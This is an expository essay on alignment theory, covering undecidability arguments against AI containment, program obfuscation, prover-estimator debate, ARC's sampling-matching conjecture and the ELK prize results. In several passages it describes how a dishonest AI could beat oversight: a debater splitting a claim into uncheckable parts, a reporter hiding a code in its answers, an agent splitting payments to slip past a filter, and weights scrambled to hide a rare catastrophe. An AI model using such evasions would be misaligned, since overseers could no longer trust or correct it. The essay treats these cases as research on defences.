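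The claim that reward hacking is inevitable depends on more specific assumptions. One of the proofs behind it concerns agents that learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. If two agents differ only about an event with a probability of one in a million, they need on the order of a million samples to notice. An event can be so rare that no feasible number of samples would be enough. But a developer who suspects what the dangerous event is can test it deliberately instead of waiting for it to appear in a sample.

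### Programs that no procedure can judge

The broadest impossibility claims come from computability theory. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) argues that nobody can build a reliable container for an AI far more intelligent than people. The argument starts from the *halting problem*, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input, which makes the problem *undecidable*.

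Alfonseca and colleagues show that predicting harm is at least as difficult:

1. Suppose a checker could always determine, in finite time, whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if and only if T eventually stops.
4. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem by examining the new program, which is impossible.

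Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behavior, not its code, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof has the form "every checker fails on some program". It doesn't identify a program that every checker gets wrong, and no such program exists. For any given program, either a checker that always answers "harmful" is right or one that always answers "harmless" is. These checkers succeed by luck, like "always left", but developers have a better option than luck. They don't need to judge every possible program. They need one useful program that they can show to be safe, and they can choose which program to write. A program that adds two numbers and then stops is easy to verify, despite the halting problem. (The proof that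 no procedure can obfuscate every program leaves room for exceptions in the same way.)

The goal that Alfonseca and colleagues rule out is also stricter than safety. They define a container as something that stops the AI when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A checker could instead block every program that it fails to verify as harmless within an hour. It would block many harmless programs, so it isn't a container in their sense, but it would never have to solve the halting problem. However, it might not let any useful programs through.

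Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they expect that no sufficiently powerful AI would be so restricted. They argue that a superintelligent AI has to be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input to solve problems such as epidemics and climate change. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering, and their theorem doesn't support it. An AI might make great progress on epidemics without being willing to run every program anyone gives it.

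In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI and propose building AIs that people can check. Developers would start with components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations for each input, so it always stops, and it still does if developers add another layer.

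If the network's input is L bits long, alignment becomes decidable, because a developer can in principle check the network's output for all 2^L possible inputs. At a million checks a second, this takes about one second for 20 bits, but 40 quadrillion years for 100 bits, the length of about twelve characters of text. A judge with realistic computing power would still have to treat exhaustive checking as unavailable for inputs that long.

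Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter in which a second program, the judge function, checks each output before the AI releases it. If the function rejects an output, the system substitutes a harmless one that the function accepts, so every released output has the function's approval, regardless of how the network works inside.

The guarantee depends on a correct judge function, which Melo and colleagues assume someone has already written. They identify writing one as the main practical difficulty. For the code-labeling agent, the function would have to recognize faults that the engineer can't see, which is the problem the developers started with.

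In an earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain that a language model is easy to stop because developers can limit the length of its answer. An agent that calls the model in a loop has no such limit unless someone adds one. The filter also examines outputs one at a time, so if it blocks any payment above $100, an agent can still make 1,000 payments of $10.

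Melo and colleagues propose forcing the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. This makes it possible in principle to check everything the agent could do, but the check may still be far too slow. They give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable limit, in contrast to 2^1,000,000. A computer that performs a billion operations a second would take 38 million years to perform 2⁸⁰, and a million such computers would take 38 years. Stopping also doesn't make an AI aligned, as Melo and colleagues emphasize, because an agent can do its damage on the first step and stop on the second.

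Their reply still refutes the claim that undecidability makes alignment impossible, because it shows that at least some systems can be proved aligned. Nobody has shown that these include a system as capable as the unaligned benchmark.

The broader claim still appears in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), which uses the halting problem to argue that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable for sufficiently general AI. A result based on the halting problem shows that no procedure can correctly decide whether each system of some kind has a given property. Concluding that alignment is unattainable also requires showing that nobody could deliberately build a particular system that is provably aligned.

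Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose to manage misalignment by letting diverse agents counterbalance each other. They tested the idea in ten ethical debates among language models, with 1,029 comments in total. Contrarian participants changed the opinions of openly available models more often than those of proprietary ones. The debates measured shifts in models' stated opinions, so they are weak evidence about whether a mixture of misaligned agents would prevent harm. If the undecidability argument rules out every attempt to control one general AI, it also rules out every attempt to guarantee that a group of them will stay in balance. It is then a universal objection and gives no reason to prefer the mixture.

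### Four questions for an impossibility claim

Suppose a developer trains a code checker on an engineer's labels, and the checker approves a program with a hidden fault. The developer cites Theorem 5.2 and asks to be excused. A judge should ask four questions:

1. **Which methods does the proof cover?** Theorem 5.2 covers indifferent strategies. The developer has the complete model, so the comparison class also includes strategies that use its internals to favor an honest agent.
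2. **What goal does it rule out?** It rules out certainty of an honest agent. If the standard only asks for honesty in this case, a method could meet it without offering certainty.
3. **What does it assume?** The engineer has to be right about all the training code. If the labels contain learnable mistakes, Theorem 5.1 is the relevant result, and the developer may be at fault for using them.
4. **What is the nearest method that escapes?** It could be an objective based on the model's internals. The judge should ask whether the developer could have afforded it and whether there is any evidence that it works.

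The same questions apply to the other results:

| Result | Methods covered | Goal ruled out | Main assumption | Nearest escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedl, Theorem 5.1 | Strategies that return a robustly capable agent | Any honest agent | The evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training | Removing those mistakes from the training data |
| Nayebi, general bound | All communication protocols | Agreement on every objective for less than the minimum cost | The worst objectives and starting probabilities | Agreeing on fewer objectives |
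| Alfonseca and colleagues | Checkers that have to judge every program | Always giving the right answer in finite time | The AI can run any program | Building a program that people can verify |

In the code checker's case, the developer can't use the theorem as an excuse, because the proof covers only some of the methods in the comparison class. Whether any method could have worked remains unresolved until a critic names one that would have caught the fault within the budget.

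## Comparing three published guarantees with the standard

When researchers prove that a goal is impossible, they can aim for the best achievable result instead. Cryptographers did this after learning that they can't always hide how a program works. Theorists of AI debate and of neural networks have since offered similar guarantees, in which a method does as well as some alternative or succeeds under some condition. None of these researchers set out to apply the relative standard, but we can still compare their guarantees with it. For each guarantee, we need to know which alternatives it covers, which failures it allows, whether those failures were really unavoidable, and how much of it anyone has proved.

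### Hiding how a program works

An *obfuscator* rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is hard to understand. A company might use one to let customers run its software without learning how it works. The most ambitious goal is *black-box obfuscation*, which requires that people can efficiently work out nothing from the scrambled code that they couldn't have worked out just by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs.

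As a goal for every program, this is an absolute guarantee. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can provide it. The core of their proof uses two programs that share two secret random numbers, α and β:

1. The *lock* outputs β if its input is α, and 0 for any other input.
2. The *tester* takes the code of another program as its input and runs it on α. It outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.
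3. Anyone with the code of both programs can feed the lock to the tester and get a 1. Scrambling doesn't prevent this, because a scrambled lock still behaves like a lock.
4. Anyone with two sealed boxes has no code to feed in. To tell the lock from a program that always outputs 0, they would have to guess α, which is hopeless if α is long enough.
5. The scrambled code therefore reveals something that the sealed boxes hide.

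Barak and colleagues also merged the two programs into one, which takes more work because the merged program has to handle its own code as an input.

The same family of programs defeats every obfuscator. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) explains that the secret fact can be computed from *any* code that implements a program in the family. The family is therefore an unsolvable case for the black-box goal.

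Some other programs are easier to protect. Cryptographers have shown, under various assumptions, that a program that only checks a password can meet the black-box goal by storing the password in scrambled form. In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, Goldwasser and Kalai agree that Barak's examples, such as the lock and tester, are contrived, but argue that many programs that are more natural probably can't meet the goal either if an attacker has some extra information.

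### As good as any equivalent program

Goldwasser and Rothblum proposed a relative goal instead. An obfuscator is *best-possible* if anything people can efficiently learn from the scrambled code, they could also efficiently learn from any other program that does the same thing and has the same length as the original. They acknowledge that this gives "no absolute guarantee about what information is hidden".

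For example, a company might have two equally long versions of a payroll program, one with the programmer's name in a line that never runs and the other with a customer's address there instead. A best-possible obfuscator can't reveal either detail, because each is missing from one of the versions. It can reveal only what every equally long version reveals. This standard is much more demanding than requiring that no other version be better in every respect. Unlike the ski-rental comparison, it also doesn't allow a shortfall by some factor.

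It isn't obvious that one obfuscator could match every rival program at once. Goldwasser and Rothblum show what this would take by linking their definition to an older one from Barak and colleagues. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* makes any two equivalent programs of the same length look alike, in the sense that no efficient test can tell which one the obfuscator started from. Goldwasser and Rothblum prove that, for efficient obfuscators, the two definitions are equivalent:

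- **From best-possible to indistinguishable.** Let P and Q be equivalent programs of the same length. By definition, there is an efficient procedure that starts from Q and produces something that looks like scrambled P. The same procedure also produces something that looks like scrambled Q. Scrambled P and scrambled Q must therefore look like each other.
- **From indistinguishable to best-possible.** Suppose that someone learns a fact from scrambled P. Anyone who has Q can scramble it and study the result in the same way. Scrambled Q looks just like scrambled P, so they learn the same fact.

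The second half of the proof shows how one method can do as well as any other. If Q hides something well, obfuscating Q can't expose it, and obfuscated P looks no different from obfuscated Q, so obfuscated P hides it too. The obfuscator has to be efficient, because otherwise a person with Q couldn't run the obfuscator on it.

The length limit is a budget on the comparison class. A longer program might hide more, and the definition compares the scrambled code only with programs as long as the original. A developer who wants to match longer programs can add useless code to the original before scrambling it. (This follows from the definition, though Goldwasser and Rothblum don't discuss it.)

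### When the best possible is poor

Goldwasser and Rothblum show that a best-possible obfuscator can still reveal everything. They use *ordered binary decision diagrams*, simple programs that read their input once, from left to right, and branch on each bit. A diagram that accepts only the password 1011 can be a chain of four steps, where the right bit leads onward and the wrong bit leads to rejection.

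Every function has a unique smallest diagram, and a computer can find it quickly for diagrams of reasonable size. An obfuscator that outputs the smallest diagram is perfectly best-possible among diagrams, since it returns the same result for all equivalent diagrams. But anyone can still read the password by following the chain in that result.

The leak is unavoidable if the comparison class contains only diagrams, because anyone can reduce any equivalent diagram to the same chain. But an ordinary program that stores a scrambled password might keep the password secret, so if the class includes ordinary programs, the judge should no longer excuse the leak.

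Within a stated class, though, every leak the definition permits is unavoidable, because the definition permits a leak only if people could extract the same information from every equivalent program of the same length.

It is uncertain whether such obfuscators exist. Goldwasser and Rothblum didn't construct one for all programs, and they showed that a stricter version, which would have to fool even observers with unlimited computing power, is probably unattainable. Achieving it for a simple class of logical formulas would collapse the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of increasingly hard classes of problems that most theorists believe has infinitely many distinct levels. An obfuscator that only has to fool observers with realistic computing power is more likely to exist, and according to ARC, most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible.

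### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

When two AIs debate a hard question before a human judge, one splits its answer into smaller claims and the other challenges one of these. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can check. A debate about a large software change might end with a dispute over which version of a library the company uses. The judge can look this up without understanding the rest of the code.

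Early theory on debate assumed that both AIs had unlimited computing power. When their computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims that nobody can check. This *obfuscated arguments problem* also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent Bob knows that she is wrong somewhere, but to say where, he would have to find a factor, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this being too hard.

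Bob could guess, but if one range in ten is wrong at each stage, his chance of choosing correctly six times in a row is one in a million. Almost every debate would end with a true claim about a range without factors, so the judge would side with Alice.

### An opponent who only gives odds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice becomes the *prover* and Bob becomes the *estimator*:

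1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks each answer is.
2. Alice splits the question into subclaims and explains how the answer follows from them.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

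Alice earns points if Bob's later probabilities, or the person's final judgment, show that Bob was wrong in the direction she said. Otherwise she earns nothing or loses points.

Bob can now reply well to the ten ranges by saying that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she will probably choose a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten in the same way, his estimates will be off by about 1 point. She therefore gains very little from an argument that would have won under the old rules.

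The main theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation* extends this to every strategy that a dishonest prover could use. For any prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't, on average, tell from the truth. The estimator needs only a limited amount of extra computation, but the limit grows quickly with the number of subclaims at each stage. With *q* subclaims, it contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that *q* is small. (The bound describes one way to construct the estimator, so a cheaper one may exist.)

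### What stability means

Under the new rules, Bob can also assign slightly too low probabilities to the subclaims of a *true* argument, and these small errors may make its conclusion look false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if her argument is *stable*.

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are related. When ρ is small, small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

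*Avoiding Obfuscation* gives the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. With 12 studies, 8 are positive and 4 are negative. The claim that most studies support the drug fails if two of the positive studies are flawed, because this leaves a 6–6 tie. If those two are chosen at random, each positive study has a 25% chance of being flawed, and the claim is certain to be wrong. Since 100% is four times 25%, ρ is 4, and it is still 4 with 1,200 studies in the same proportions.

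In a mathematical proof with 100 steps, every step has to be right. If one randomly chosen step is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being the wrong one, but the proof certainly fails. So ρ is 100, and longer proofs are even less stable.

| Argument | Chance that each part is wrong | Chance that the conclusion is wrong | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 12 studies are positive | 25% for each positive study | 100% | 4 |
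| A proof with 100 steps | 1% for each step | 100% | 100 |

Bob can defeat a true but unstable argument because his error on each step can be small. If he claims that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, he gives the correct conclusion a probability of zero, yet his estimate for each step is off by only 1 percentage point, so Alice can't gain much by challenging any of them. To dismiss the drug studies in the same way, Bob has to be off by at least 25 points on one study, and Alice can challenge that one.

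The definition uses the probability that each subclaim, taken on its own, is wrong. An earlier version used conditional probabilities, which depend on what is true of the other subclaims, and this led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error, and the current version is dated July 2026.

### What the debate theorem guarantees

The theorem gives each side one guarantee. If an honest prover has a stable way to split each question and can answer every subclaim correctly, she can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) points on nearly all questions, where *d* is the depth of the debate, whatever the estimator does. An estimator can limit any prover's average earnings to 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the fraction of questions that prover answers correctly, plus a small error.

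With ρ = 4 and *d* = 2, a fully honest prover can earn at least 1/64 of a point, or about 0.0156. An estimator can limit a prover who is right on 80% of questions to about 0.0125. Training can use this difference of about 0.003 to favor honesty, as long as the small error is well below that.

An honest estimator doesn't need stability, because Bob can stop Alice from profiting from a false claim even when her argument is unstable. The theorem therefore allows a debate to reject true claims but not to reward false ones, which is preferable for a decision like the one about the power grid.

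However, the guarantee applies to averages over many questions, while the relative standard applies to each case. A prover could answer 99.9% of questions correctly and still be wrong on one about the power grid. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and think some kind of average is necessary, but they haven't proved that it is.

### True claims that the debate rejects

Some true claims have no stable argument that the prover can find. The debate rejects them because its rules provide no way to distinguish them from false claims with equally unstable arguments. Whether these claims are unsolvable cases depends on which other methods the comparison class contains.

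A theorem with a long proof is the clearest example of a claim that a method other than debate could settle. Programs such as Lean check every step of a formal proof, so they can check a thousand steps as reliably as ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates could require Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. If the comparison class includes proof checkers, a debate that rejects a provable theorem has failed in a solvable case.

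An earlier kind of debate, from 2024, avoids obfuscation in another way. The debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. This can take far more resources, so the method counts only if the budget allows for it.

Splitting the proof more gently doesn't avoid the cost. Alice could divide it into two halves, then divide one of those, and so on. Each split has a ρ of only 2, because the conclusion depends on just two subclaims. But a 100-step proof needs about seven rounds, and the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^*d*. Since 2^7 is 128, checking all 100 steps would be no more expensive. (This is a calculation from the theorem's formulas, with constant factors ignored.)

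The theorem therefore allows too many exceptions if the judge applies it to every true claim that can be settled within the budget. Nobody knows whether the exception is justified for an unstable claim about messy evidence that has no formal proof and no written argument that fits the budget. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether stability is necessary even for debates of this kind, so the judge should leave those cases open too.

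### Matching random sampling

The usual way to find out how often an AI misbehaves is to run it on many random inputs and count how often it does. ARC is trying to do at least as well by analyzing the network's structure. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that this is always possible with the same amount of compute.

Structure matters most for rare events. In ARC's example, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one, or more than 30,000 years at a million runs a second. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million runs, or three seconds, and multiplying them gives the probability of a catastrophe.

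Those figures are rough. A million runs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition, and estimating each probability to within about 10% takes closer to 100 million runs. More importantly, the saving depends on the conditions being independent. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Someone has to show from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, because they can't check this by waiting for catastrophes.

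To state the principle, let M be a type of network with parameters θ. It takes a context *c* and a random input *x*. For each context, let μ(*c*) be the average output over *x*, and let V(*c*) be the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that for every M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π, at most roughly as long as θ, with the following properties for every ε > 0:

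- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- The average of (G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − μ(*c*))² over all contexts is at most ε² times the average of V(*c*).
- G is *mechanistic*, meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure.

If ε is 0.01, the time limit is about 10,000 runs and the permitted squared error is the variance divided by 10,000, which is exactly the error expected from sampling 10,000 inputs.

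The context is included to stop the explanation from simply stating the average output, which the estimator could then copy. With a 100-bit context, there are about 10³⁰ averages, far too many to list in an explanation the size of the network.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

Without the third condition, sampling itself would trivially satisfy the principle. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior.

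In an overview of its research, ARC applies the rule to a question about whole numbers. Every number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose 510 of the first 1,000 numbers score +1 and 490 score −1, for a total of 20. Someone using sampling would divide by 1,000 and estimate an average of 0.02. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the scores are balanced and unrelated, so it counts the numbers it hasn't examined as adding zero to the total. It divides 20 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000002.

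If the scores did lean toward +1, this estimate would be poor. ARC's view is that the imbalance would then have a reason, which someone could give the estimator as part of the explanation π. The mechanistic approach may choose at random what to examine, as long as it doesn't rely on the rest being similar.

ARC wants this restriction because training may have shaped a network to look good on the inputs that people examine, and an estimator that never generalizes from those inputs is harder to fool. The principle is still difficult to judge because "mechanistic" has no agreed definition, and without one nobody can prove or refute a statement about all mechanistic estimators.

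### How much the principle excuses

The principle compares an estimator with random sampling, so an estimator can meet it while making errors as large as those expected from sampling. For rare events, these errors can be much larger than the probability being estimated. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion and the budget is a million runs, the expected squared error of sampling is about 10⁻⁹ divided by 10⁶, or 10⁻¹⁵. An estimator that always outputs zero uses no information about the network, yet its squared error is only 10⁻¹⁸, a thousand times smaller.

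It follows from the definition that matching sampling at a given budget doesn't protect against catastrophes too rare to appear within that budget. In the three-condition example, a method that uses the structure does far better than sampling, so the case is solvable even though a wrong answer would still satisfy the principle. ARC knows that matching isn't enough. It hopes that an estimator that can match sampling on *every* network would greatly outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

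ARC researchers also argue that matching simple sampling would mean matching every sampling method, including sophisticated ones that concentrate on the most informative inputs:

1. Take any sampling method that makes random choices and is correct on average.
2. Treat the whole method as a new kind of network, with the random choices as its input. Its average output is the quantity that people want to estimate.
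3. Apply the principle to this new network with ε = 1. A mechanistic estimator must then be at least as accurate as one run of the sophisticated method, in about the same time.

This would widen the comparison class from one method to a very large family. ARC's researchers say only that the conclusion "almost follows", because the principle allows a different estimator for each type of network, and each rival method creates a new type. The argument also applies only to methods that are correct on average. Many good shortcuts are slightly wrong in a consistent direction, and matching their average output would reproduce the error.

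### Proofs for random networks

The strongest results so far concern untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are simple networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to each sum. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output over random inputs.

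For example, a single unit's average output can be calculated without sampling. If the unit's input follows a standard bell curve, and it outputs the input when positive and 0 otherwise, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling 10,000 inputs would typically give an answer off by about 0.006. In deeper layers the inputs only roughly follow bell curves, so the algorithm also tracks *cumulants*, numbers that describe averages, spreads, correlations and departures from the bell curve. It calculates these layer by layer, and tracks more of them when more accuracy is required.

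Wu and colleagues prove that a basic version of the algorithm matches sampling, up to constant factors. An improved version is faster than sampling by a factor of the network's width *n*, if the target squared error is on the order of 1/*n*² or smaller. With all constant factors set to 1, a network 1,000 units wide and a target squared error of one in a million would require about a trillion operations for sampling and about a billion for the improved algorithm.

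The proofs average over random weights and assume that the number of layers is fixed and that each unit applies a polynomial function. In experiments with a more common function, networks with four hidden layers of 256 units gave similar results. Wu and colleagues' algorithms outperformed sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer, which is encouraging for ARC's purpose. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on these algorithms.

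In 2026, ARC also shared notes on averages of random products. One problem involves random planes through the center of a sphere. Each plane has a chosen side, and the task is to estimate what fraction of the sphere lies on the chosen side of all of them. With 20 planes, the fraction averages about one in a million, because each plane halves what remains on average, but the exact value depends on how the planes are arranged. The algorithm adds one plane at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the parts most useful for the final estimate.

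ARC used the same approach to count the solutions of random logical formulas and to estimate *permanents*, which are sums of products of numbers in a grid. For the planes and the formulas, its algorithms roughly match or outperform sampling, apart from logarithmic factors. For permanents, they fall further behind sampling.

### Trained networks and hidden structure

These problems are easier than the general conjecture because random networks contain no learned structure, so the estimator doesn't need an explanation. ARC acknowledges in its overview that it doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" in which someone has to identify structure and give it to the estimator. The researcher who wrote the overview adds that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, also describes the principle as a conjecture.

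Even if a suitable explanation always exists, people might be unable to find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the conjecture, in which another algorithm builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as training does. If the two took equally long, the developer would need twice as much computation.

One reason to watch a network's training is that its weights could be obfuscated. ARC worries that someone could scramble them so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn anything from them beyond the network's inputs and outputs. Barak and colleagues proved that this standard, called black-box obfuscation, is unattainable for some programs. Indistinguishability obfuscation is only guaranteed to hide whatever some equivalent program of the same length would hide, but that could still be enough to conceal a rare catastrophe.

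A case that cannot be solved from the finished weights alone might be solvable for a developer who also recorded the training. Methods that use the training record therefore belong in that developer's comparison class, but not in the comparison class for an auditor who receives only the weights.

| | Best-possible obfuscation | Prover-estimator debate | Matching sampling principle |
|---|---|---|---|
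| What is the comparison? | Every equivalent program as long as the original | An honest prover who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim | Random sampling at the same cost |
| What does it excuse? | Leaks that every such program shares | Rejecting true claims that have no stable argument | Errors no larger than sampling would be expected to make |
| Could no method have avoided those failures? | None in the stated class, by definition | Some could: a proof checker can settle some of the claims | Some could: structure can reveal events too rare for sampling |
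| What have researchers proved? | Equivalence with indistinguishability obfuscation, but not that an efficient obfuscator exists for all programs | Both sides' guarantees, on average and under the stated conditions | Results for wide random networks; the general principle is a conjecture |

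## Judging a case with neither a working method nor an impossibility proof

In most disputed cases, every known method fails and nobody has proved that every possible method must. A reviewer can't excuse the failure, because an undiscovered method might work, but can't count it as an avoidable fault either, because nobody has named a method that would have succeeded. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) has been in this position since ARC described the problem in December 2021.

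Christiano and colleagues at ARC expected that after a year of work, by the end of 2022, they would be much closer to solving ELK or to understanding what makes it so difficult. They saw little reason to think they were stuck, since nobody had thoroughly explored even some of the simplest approaches.

### The 2022 prize contest

The Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose solutions in January and February 2022. According to its *ELK prize results* (2022), it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Excluding honorable mentions, the average prize was about $7,800.

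Winning a prize didn't mean solving ELK. ARC gave prizes to proposals that it thought could handle every counterexample it had listed so far, and it then described new counterexamples to the winners. These are some of the main families:

| Proposal | How a dishonest reporter could still do well | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | It uses that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that would fit the video | Honorable mention |
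| Penalize reporters that someone could adapt to predict human behavior | It contains a model of human reasoning in a form too scrambled to adapt | Honorable mention |
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | It hides a code in its answers | Prize, if the proposal blocked simple codes |
| Penalize large changes in the answers after small changes in the predictor's state | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the honest answer | Prize |
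| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | When a predictor starts to reason in a new way, the reporter imitates people for that part | Prize |

The hidden code shows how these exchanges developed. Suppose the reporter has to help a second AI guess the predictor's internal state. People are unsure of the answers to many questions, so the reporter can use its answers to those questions as a code. With 20 such yes-or-no questions, it can send any of about a million messages, and none of its answers has to be true.

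Contestants replied by requiring the answers to be consistent with each other, which makes a code much harder to construct. ARC's next counterexample used facts unconnected to any other question, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The reporter can invent these without contradicting itself. A developer could avoid irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, there are also relevant details that can't be determined from the video.

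ARC considered this a substantially more pessimistic assumption than the one the simple code needed, so it gave these proposals prizes. The contest therefore made the case more specific for a reviewer. The best proposals are harder to defeat than the original strategy of training on easy questions.

One of the new counterexamples may not work. Some contestants suggested compressing the predictor's state so that it could still answer questions but would no longer reveal what a person would believe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that the best compression might rely on simulating a person. The simplest way to do this would involve listing every possible world, and ARC says it isn't clear that a practical version exists. So a reviewer doesn't know whether the proposal fails, let alone whether another method would succeed.

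Most of the proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. Several of the counterexamples also depend on the assumption that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating what the predictor knows. If someone showed that translation was simpler and faster in a given case, several rejected proposals might work there.

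### From reporters to explanations

By November 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was concentrating on explaining the predictor's behavior, an approach that its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes. In the SmartVault, a predictor normally forecasts video of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will be there. If it forecasts the same video because someone will tamper with the cameras, the forecast has a different cause. A system that could detect this difference would catch the theft.

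This research would also give a clearer answer if it failed. The Alignment Research Center argued that finding an explanation is a well-posed search problem once "explanation" is formally defined. If the search proved intractable, that would be an important obstacle to understanding neural networks in general.

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose a narrower goal, estimating a network's outputs more accurately than random sampling can. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this goal more concrete than the earlier ones. The original idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, has made less progress. One ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that nobody had managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it was mostly on hold.

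After leaving ARC, Matolcsi examined several difficulties with its program in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). Christiano commented in 2026 that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of these questions, though he didn't know whether readers would find them more comforting.

Christiano, who had by then returned to lead ARC, says in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior itself, which gradient descent already does. He gives this less than even odds. ARC acknowledged in a reply to a reader that it can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

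He also gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. This isn't an estimate of the chance that ELK is solvable, because ARC's goals are different from ELK and the figure also depends on how quickly one organization can work.

Experiments with current models have had mixed results. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites earlier work in which models could often estimate whether their own answers were correct, and researchers found truth-related information inside a model without using labels. This suggests that there is often knowledge to elicit. But in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques meant for tasks that people can't supervise, and none performed reliably well on three realistic challenges.

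ARC's latest blog posts are mostly about estimation, and none contains a solution to ELK or a proof that it can't be solved. Researchers now better understand what makes ELK difficult, but they don't know whether every method within the budget must fail.

### Why Christiano expected an answer

Christiano was optimistic in 2021 partly because, in his experience, people surprisingly often either solve theoretical problems or learn why they can't. In *My research methodology*, he admits that this class of problems is hard to define, but thinks it contains almost all of mathematics and theoretical computer science. He saw something similar in engineering, where people eventually learn either how to improve a machine, such as a rocket, or what limits it.

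One exception is P versus NP, the unsettled question of, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano pointed out that even there, researchers have learned why certain kinds of proof can't work. He thought such problems were rare, and that worst-case alignment would still be worth working on if it was one of them.

His main doubt was that alignment is stated much less precisely than most theoretical problems. Nobody has defined a "plausible story" of failure, or listed what a method may assume about the world. He replied that cryptography also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and gradually developed exact definitions. He believed there was a precise problem to find in alignment too.

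Even if he was right, it matters whether anyone has found it yet. A vague problem can have a convincing solution, because people can build the system and test it. But a proof that no method works needs an exact definition of what would count as working. Friedl and co-authors had to define honesty formally before they could prove anything about ELK, and they did so by assuming that people and the AI share concepts.

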